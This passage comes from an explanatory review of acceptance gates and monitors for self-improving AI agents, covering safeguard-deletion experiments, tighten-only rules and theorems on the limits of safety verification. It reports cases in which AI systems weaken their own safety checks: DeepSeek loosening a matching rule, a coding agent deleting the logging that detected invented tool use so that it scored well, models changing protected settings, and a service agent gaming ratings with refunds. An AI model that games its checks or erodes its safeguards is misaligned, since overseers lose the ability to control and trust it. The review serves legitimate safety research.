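The second method tests a proposed harness with each safeguard removed in turn, and accepts it only if every reduced version is still protected. An exact test would preserve a margin of 2 when the system deletes whole safeguards. The study's version used 30 runs for each removal, which sometimes missed a harm rate above 5 percent, and four of the six AppWorld harnesses ended with a margin of 1. In the three-step version of OpsSim, this gate protected all six harnesses by keeping three safeguards in each, but the agent's ticket completion rate was 35 percentage points lower than under the simple gate. The method checks whether safeguards are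 present and effective, not how they are worded, and DeepSeek weakened the matching rule in all three free-rewriting loops that used it.

### How far the results reach

These experiments measure how gates respond to repeated proposals to delete safeguards, not how often an ordinary self-improving system would make them. In 393 of the 411 loops, the researchers planted the deletions. In the 18 free-rewriting loops, DeepSeek had instructions to cut costs, which encourages it to trim checks. Eight of those 18 used either the simple gate, a variant of it that checks each half of the batch, or the significance test. In these eight, the gates accepted a change that weakened an intact safeguard in 7.8 percent of generations, and one that weakened the owner labels or the matching rule in 3.1 percent.

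Written safeguards also matter only if the model would otherwise do the harm. In a simulated retail service, the researchers deleted the instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a customer's records, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. In a privacy simulation with no written safeguard, it leaked nothing in 72 runs. Deleting such an instruction does no harm until the operator switches to a model that doesn't take the same precautions by default.

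The researchers registered 177 predictions before the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held and 6 could not be scored. Among the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held. In three others, the effect was in the predicted direction but too small. In two, the effect was stronger than predicted, and in the last two, a gate designed to detect harm worked less well than expected. None of these failures reverses a main claim, but the drift explanation is partly after the fact, because the researchers had expected selection in AppWorld and turned to drift when a new sample did not confirm it.

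### What a tighten-only rule would have blocked

None of the ten gates was a tighten-only rule, so we can only infer how one would have affected these loops. A tighten-only rule covering the list of safeguards would, by definition, have rejected every planted deletion, and all 393 of those loops would have kept their original safeguards. It would have worked equally well against drift and selection because it does not depend on the test score.

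The rule would have been less reliable if it had compared only what the harness permits. The general rule forbids everything the matching rule forbids, so deleting only the matching rule permits nothing new and passes the subset test. Yet DeepSeek followed the matching rule more reliably, misusing credentials in 0.8 percent of runs with that rule alone and in 16.7 percent with the general rule alone. The owner labels forbid nothing, so the subset test would also ignore their removal, although they were the safeguard that the weaker model relied on most.

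A tighten-only rule would therefore preserve the redundancy margin only if it compared safeguards one by one and covered both prohibitions and information such as labels. Edge SkillGuard's guard-by-guard comparison comes closer to this than Progent's comparison of whole policies.

In the three-step version of OpsSim, the rule would have kept all four safeguards, and with all four the agent completed only 27 percent of the final set of ordinary tickets. It completed 95 percent when one well-chosen safeguard was frozen. The operator could have removed the other three, but would first have had to find out that they were unnecessary.

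The closest thing to a test of such a rule on free rewriting is a replay of what would have happened if an AI judge had vetoed every change that weakened or removed a safeguard. The judge would have blocked all seven accepted changes that relaxed a check and allowed the three that did not. It did much worse on GEPA's proposals. Of the 17 rewrites it flagged, only 2 relaxed a rule, and 13 replaced the matching rule with a stricter one. It also failed to flag the new note template. A judge that makes both kinds of error would send many harmless changes to the operator and still let some harmful ones through.

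Soni's software enforces a tighten-only rule, but the published comparison is between a gate that learns under that rule and a fixed gate. It doesn't include a gate that is free to loosen.

### Losses in other self-improving systems

Other studies have found safety declining as systems improve themselves, usually without anyone planting the change. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code removed the logging used to detect invented tool use, and so scored well without solving the problem. In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible general explanation that also fits selection in OpsSim. An update's success in one setting is evidence that it is useful, but not that it is safe to reuse elsewhere. They do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

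A user's request may also lead a system to loosen its limits, as Hossain and Mahmud found with GPT-5.6 Luna. In their small pilot on two more models without any safeguard, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved a change to a protected setting in 5 of 11 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 8 of 11. Each model attempted each request only once, so these figures are poor estimates of the rates, but they make it less likely that the behaviour is peculiar to one model.

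*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of measurements. The researchers tested systems that improve by retraining themselves, storing experience, making tools or reorganising their workflow, and found safety problems in all four kinds.

One experiment used a coding agent that summarises what it learned from past tasks and consults the summaries later. Before it had any summaries, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of learning from ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 percent.

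In another experiment, a program called AFlow rearranged an agent's workflow to solve more coding problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step raised the refusal rate to 13.1 percent.

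The decline could be gradual or sudden. Models that retrained on tasks they had written for themselves became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

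In these cases, the systems lost safe behaviour without deleting a written limit. A tighten-only rule on spending, file access or permitted tools would not have stopped the coding agent from learning to refuse less, but it could have limited some of the consequences. For example, a refund ceiling that the service agent could not raise would have capped each payment, though not the number of refunds.

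Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to prevent such losses by monitoring. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 189 tasks, divided equally among writing code, solving mathematical problems and answering questions truthfully. The model revised its answers over up to 20 cycles, using feedback on the previous attempt. The monitoring software checked each answer against a list of constraints and calculated an index of how far the answer had moved from the first one in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical pattern. The researchers calibrated the index's alarm threshold on 18 tasks and set it at 0.44.

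The model broke no constraints in code or mathematics, where its scores rose by 18.3 and 16.8 percent. Many of the code constraints were easy to check, such as whether the program was valid and which libraries it imported. In truthful answering, scores rose by only 3.8 percent and the software recorded 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 overconfident claims. The index averaged 0.35 on those tasks, which gave little warning of the violations. The process could continue after a violation because the rule for stopping on constraints applied only when an answer met none of them.

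Sahoo and colleagues expect that a system without these checks would have done worse, but they did not test one, so the results do not show that the checks prevented anything. The paper also reports the share of tasks on which the answers settled down as both 27.5 and 91.5 percent, and the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18. The model revised answers to one task at a time under thresholds that stayed fixed after calibration, so the experiment could not show whether a system able to change those thresholds would loosen them.

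## Whether a system can keep improving while its acceptance gate only gets stricter

The significance test that kept every AppWorld harness protected in *Masked Erosion* also rejected most small improvements. A gate that keeps getting stricter may eventually reject nearly all of them. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) proves that this must happen to a large class of gates if they keep their total risk finite.

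### Finite risk and endless progress

Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the change proposed at cycle *n* if that change is dangerous. Let TPRₙ, for "true positive rate", be the chance that it accepts the change if the change is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

Risk: δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

Progress: TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

A gate with a constant error rate fails the risk condition. Suppose every proposal is dangerous and the gate accepts 1 percent of them. The chance that it has accepted none is 37 percent after 100 cycles and 0.7 percent after 500, and it approaches zero as the cycles continue. If the rate at cycle *n* is instead 0.01/*n*², the rates over all cycles sum to about 0.016, so the chance of ever accepting a dangerous change is at most 1.6 percent. The progress condition excludes gates that limit risk by rejecting everything. If the true positive rates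 (TPRs) had a finite sum, the gate would accept only a finite number of safe changes, and the system would eventually stop changing.

The actual risk also depends on how often the system proposes something dangerous. A gate with a constant error rate could still keep total risk finite if dangerous proposals became rare quickly enough, but nothing in the self-improvement loop ensures that they will.

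Some designers deliberately allow a constant rate of wrong acceptances. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a gate that limits the chance of accepting a useless change to 5 percent per proposal but sets no limit for the whole run. Like McNemar's test, the gate counts only the problems that one version solves and the other does not. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, so eight wins in a row at the start are enough. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so 100 useless proposals could lead to up to five wrong acceptances on average.

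In tests on small language models that revised their own prompts, the gate did better than its guarantee. One real improvement was hidden among noisy proposals, and the gate accepted only that improvement in all five runs of each model. When the gate instead accepted any change that raised the score, 30 to 42 percent of accepted changes brought no real gain. ZayxShawn also tried a version that controlled errors across the whole series of tests, but it sometimes missed the real improvement.

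### How a falling error rate stops progress

Suppose the gate gives each proposed change a safety score and accepts those above a cutoff. The scores of good and dangerous changes both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages lie two standard deviations apart. If the gate may accept a share δ of dangerous changes, the share of good changes it accepts is:

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 2)

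Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With δ falling as 0.01/*n*², the results are:

| Cycle | Dangerous changes accepted | Cutoff, in standard deviations above the dangerous average | Good changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 4% |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 0.015% |

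The cutoff has to keep rising to exclude rarer and rarer dangerous changes, and it soon excludes nearly all the good ones too. If every cycle produced a good change, the gate would accept about three in total, however long the system ran, and about two of those in the first 100 cycles.

Scrivens's Theorem 1 generalises this result. It covers any gate that classifies changes by their features, provided δₙ is at most *c*/*n*ᵖ for some *p* above 1. The proof has three steps:

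1. At each cycle, TPRₙ ≤ *C*·δₙ^β, where β lies between 0 and 1 and *C* depends on how much the two distributions differ.
2. If δₙ falls as 1/*n*ᵖ, this bound falls as 1/*n*^(*p*β).
3. If the distributions overlap enough, β can be large enough to make *p*β greater than 1, and the bounds then have a finite sum.

In the example, β can be 2/3, which makes *C* about 55. The bound at cycle 100 is then 0.55 percent, compared with the actual 0.3 percent.

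The theorem assumes that no feature belongs only to safe changes, since a gate could otherwise accept changes with that feature at no risk. It also assumes that the distributions stay the same from cycle to cycle, though Scrivens extends it to shifting distributions under stricter conditions. The theorem still holds for a committee of classifiers, because the committee's joint verdict is also a classification. It applies to changes in continuous quantities such as weights, but Scrivens lists discrete changes as a possible exception, so it does not directly cover a system that edits the text of its harness.

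It also leaves out error rates that fall very slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), which have a finite sum even though the sum of the bounds on the TPRs is infinite. In the example, such a schedule would satisfy both conditions but make little practical difference. With the same total risk of 0.016, the gate would accept about 0.6 percent of good changes at cycle 100 and about 0.01 percent at cycle 10,000.

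For a run of *N* cycles with a total risk budget *B*, Scrivens derives a ceiling that covers these slow schedules too:

most good changes accepted = *N* · TPR(*B*/*N*)

The gate reaches this ceiling by spreading the budget evenly. In the example, a budget of 0.016 lets it accept about 6 of 100 good changes, 16 of 1,000 or 210 of a million. This is better than the 1/*n*² schedule, which accepts about 2 of the first 100, but the designer has to know the length of the run in advance. The formula for the ceiling uses one fixed separation between good and dangerous changes, so it would not hold for a gate that became better at telling them apart. Scrivens nevertheless presents the ceiling as not assuming that the distributions stay the same.

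### Buying more evidence

A gate can often distinguish changes better if it tests them more. In the example, if the two groups overlap only because test results are noisy, running five times as many tests per proposal would restore the acceptance rate at cycle 100 to 37 percent without raising the error rate. At cycle 1,000, the gate would need seven times as many tests as at the start.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a gate on this principle. It gives the *k*th test an error allowance of αₖ = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)], and these allowances add up to δ. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ, provided each test is valid given everything that happened before it. For one simple test, the gate accepts a change with a true gain of μ at least a share 1 − β of the time if the number of fresh test cases exceeds:

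(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

In this formula, β is the chance of missing the gain. With a gain of 10 percentage points, a total error allowance of 5 percent and a 90 percent chance of acceptance, the gate needs about 2,400 cases for the first proposal, 5,000 for the hundredth and 6,300 for the thousandth. The gate's increasing strictness is therefore manageable. Shrinking gains are a bigger problem, because detecting a gain of 1 point takes 100 times as many cases as detecting a gain of 10 points.

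This doesn't contradict Scrivens's theorem, which assumes the gate uses a fixed set of features. Extra tests help if the problem is noise, but not if the danger never appears in the tests. The errors Wu and colleagues count are useless changes, not dangerous ones, so a designer would need a separate measure of safety to use their gate for this purpose. If the amount of evidence stays fixed, the gate loses its ability to approve good changes as its allowance runs out. Wu and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues identified this problem in 2021 for updated medical prediction models.

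In a short trial on a real model, the gate accepted one change and rejected the next. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a system that accepted any change with a positive result on eight tasks made at least one useless change in 76.5 percent of runs.

### Proving a change safe

As a solution, Scrivens proposes accepting only changes that the gate can prove safe. With sound proofs, the gate never accepts a dangerous change, so δₙ is zero at every cycle and the risk condition holds.

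The gate accepts any new weights inside a ball around weights already known to be safe. Suppose a simulated robot passes every obstacle with a margin of at least *m*, and changing its weights by a distance *d* moves its path by at most *L*·*d*. Any change smaller than *r* = *m*/*L* then leaves the robot clear of the obstacles. The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), reports a margin of 0.326 and an *L* of 44.57 for a controller with 240 weights, giving a radius of about 0.0073. The gate only has to compare a distance with this radius, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle because this check is fixed.

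The progress condition counts accepted changes but doesn't measure how much they improve the system. A controller confined to one ball can accept changes forever, but it can never perform better than the best weights in that ball. In one experiment, 200 accepted steps used up 95 percent of the radius and improved performance by about 3 percent. To move beyond the original ball, the system has to run the full safety check on its new weights and define a new ball around them, which Scrivens calls ball chaining.

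Scrivens compared the ball with 18 gates that classified changes, and reports that all 18 failed the two conditions. However, a finite run cannot test an infinite sum, and most of these gates were fixed classifiers, whose error rates would not be expected to fall. One gate that retrained on new data stalled, rejecting everything after step 42 of 500. The ball accepted all 500 changes in its own test, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers, and it accepted none at the classifiers' step size. The experiments show that small steps near a safe point are easy to approve, but not that the ball does better than the classifiers on the same proposals.

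Ball chaining can stall too. On a simulated robot arm without obstacles, the safety margin grew over ten balls and the arm kept improving. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin in a typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the ball's radius from 0.084 to 0.005, and the reward stopped rising halfway through. One of the five runs with obstacles accepted 6 dangerous changes in 400 checks. The paper's smaller controllers have proven values of *L*, but ball chaining uses estimates. If an estimate is too low, the ball is too large.

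The largest test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, by training about 1.3 million added weights. Of 200 training steps, 158 (79 percent) stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 each triggered a full safety check, and all passed. "Safe" here meant passing ten adversarial prompts, so "no detected violation" is a weak result. The guarantee is also uncertain because *L* was an estimate and because a pass rate over ten prompts can jump even when there is a limit on how fast the model's outputs change.

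Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The share of steps inside a ball barely changed, at 75.5 percent, but 20 of the 49 full checks failed and the final model did not pass. If the starting model passed, either training continued from weights that had failed a check or an unsafe change got through inside a ball. Scrivens treats the run as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check. It also shows that a proof provides little assurance when the definition of safety is too narrow.

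### Keeping the system able to learn

A gate may also need to be strict so that a system can still learn from data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a guarantee from learning theory that a learner given enough examples, whatever their source, will do nearly as well as the best model available to it. They prove that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the set of all models the system could reach has bounded capacity.

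Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can fit no matter how the points are labeled yes or no. Polynomials of degree 9 can do this for ten points on a line, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that such a polynomial has learned anything. If a system is allowed to keep raising the degree, each step can improve the fit to past data, but the amount of data needed for a reliable result grows without limit.

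The proposed gate caps capacity and accepts a change only if it reduces error on validation data by a set margin. If every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ, the system can accept at most (starting error − lowest error possible under the cap) / τ changes. With a starting error of 30 percent, a lowest possible error of 10 percent and a τ of 1 percentage point, that is 20 changes. Improvement therefore ends even if the cap and margin never get stricter.

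The theorem covers the worst case across all data sources, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well from far less data than such bounds require. A system that exceeds the cap loses its guarantee but may still learn. Wang and colleagues also let the cap rise as the amount of training data grows. Under a strict tighten-only rule, only the operator could raise the cap, so a system with ten times the data would be limited to models suited to the original amount until the operator raised it.

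This gate, like the two that the same researchers proposed in 2026, works only if the system cannot weaken it. A rule that the cap can only be lowered would meet this requirement, but so would some rules that allow limited increases.

### Proposals that refer to the gate

Even a gate with unlimited evidence can judge a proposal wrongly if the proposal's behavior can depend on the gate's verdict. The proof in *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses the kind of self-referring proposal described earlier. Suppose the current program outputs 0 on a test, and outputting 1 would be an improvement. The proposed successor runs a copy of the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so either verdict is wrong.

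Tightening the gate doesn't remove the problem, because the same construction works against every version. A gate that rejects everything avoids wrong acceptances but misses every improvement. Hiding the gate makes the construction harder to carry out, though a system can learn much about it from which proposals the gate accepts and rejects. A gate that requires a machine-checked proof of improvement can avoid all wrong acceptances, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements. It can still accept infinitely many others, so this result is compatible with Scrivens's progress condition.

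The problem goes away if the gate scores programs only on what they do within a time limit and evaluates a fixed number of proposals. A successor that ran the whole gate inside itself would exceed the time limit and count as a failure. The gate can then evaluate every proposal correctly, but only as measured by the time-limited score.

That score can rise while real performance falls. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to count, so it scores 0. With each revision, it solves one more task quickly but can no longer solve another at all. After five revisions, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. The paper's impossibility theorems do not cover gates that use input from people.

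### What a one-way rule changes

None of these papers analyses a tighten-only rule, so its effect has to be inferred from their results. The rule doesn't require a gate to keep tightening. The gate in the worked example could stop at cycle 100 and keep accepting 0.3 percent of good changes. Over the next 10,000 cycles, it would accept about 30 good changes if every proposal were good. If every proposal were dangerous, it would have about a 1 percent chance of accepting any of them. This gate fails the risk condition in the long run, but that may not matter to an operator who plans to retire the system before the risk builds up.

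So the stall comes from requiring total risk to stay finite without gathering more evidence, not from the one-way rule. A gate that could also loosen would stall too if it kept to the same falling limit on errors. But the one-way rule prevents the system from undoing the stall, whether the gate became too strict by design or through the random error described earlier.

The operator can still loosen the gate. In the example, resetting it to its starting error rate would bring the acceptance rate back to 37 percent, but each reset would add up to 1.6 percentage points to the total risk. If the gate reset itself whenever progress slowed, the total risk would have no limit, which is a good reason to have a person decide when to accept more risk.

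The rule can also prevent the system from adopting a better gate. Suppose the system proposes to run five times as many tests on each change, which would let it accept more good changes and no more dangerous ones. The new gate would accept some changes that the old one rejected, so it counts as a loosening under the subset test. A tighten-only rule on the permitted weights would similarly block ball chaining, because each new ball contains weights outside the old one. The system would have to stay inside its first ball. In the ten-prompt Qwen run, the weights ended up 234 times as far from their starting point as that ball would have allowed.

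A designer could avoid this by applying the tighten-only rule to the safety requirement instead of the gate that enforces it. The requirement might be that the gate accepts at most 1 in a million dangerous changes, and the system could then replace the gate as long as the new one met the same standard. To be 95 percent confident from testing alone that it did, the operator would need to see the new gate reject about 3 million dangerous changes without a mistake.

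A stalled gate is also easy to overlook, because a gate that rejects everything looks the same as a system that no longer proposes good changes. The operator can tell which has happened by submitting changes already known to be good. ZayxShawn did something similar by giving the models a harmful instruction whose removal was sure to help. A gate that still accepted 37 percent of good changes would reject 20 in a row only about once in 10,000 tries, while a gate that accepted 0.3 percent would reject all 20 in 94 percent of tries.
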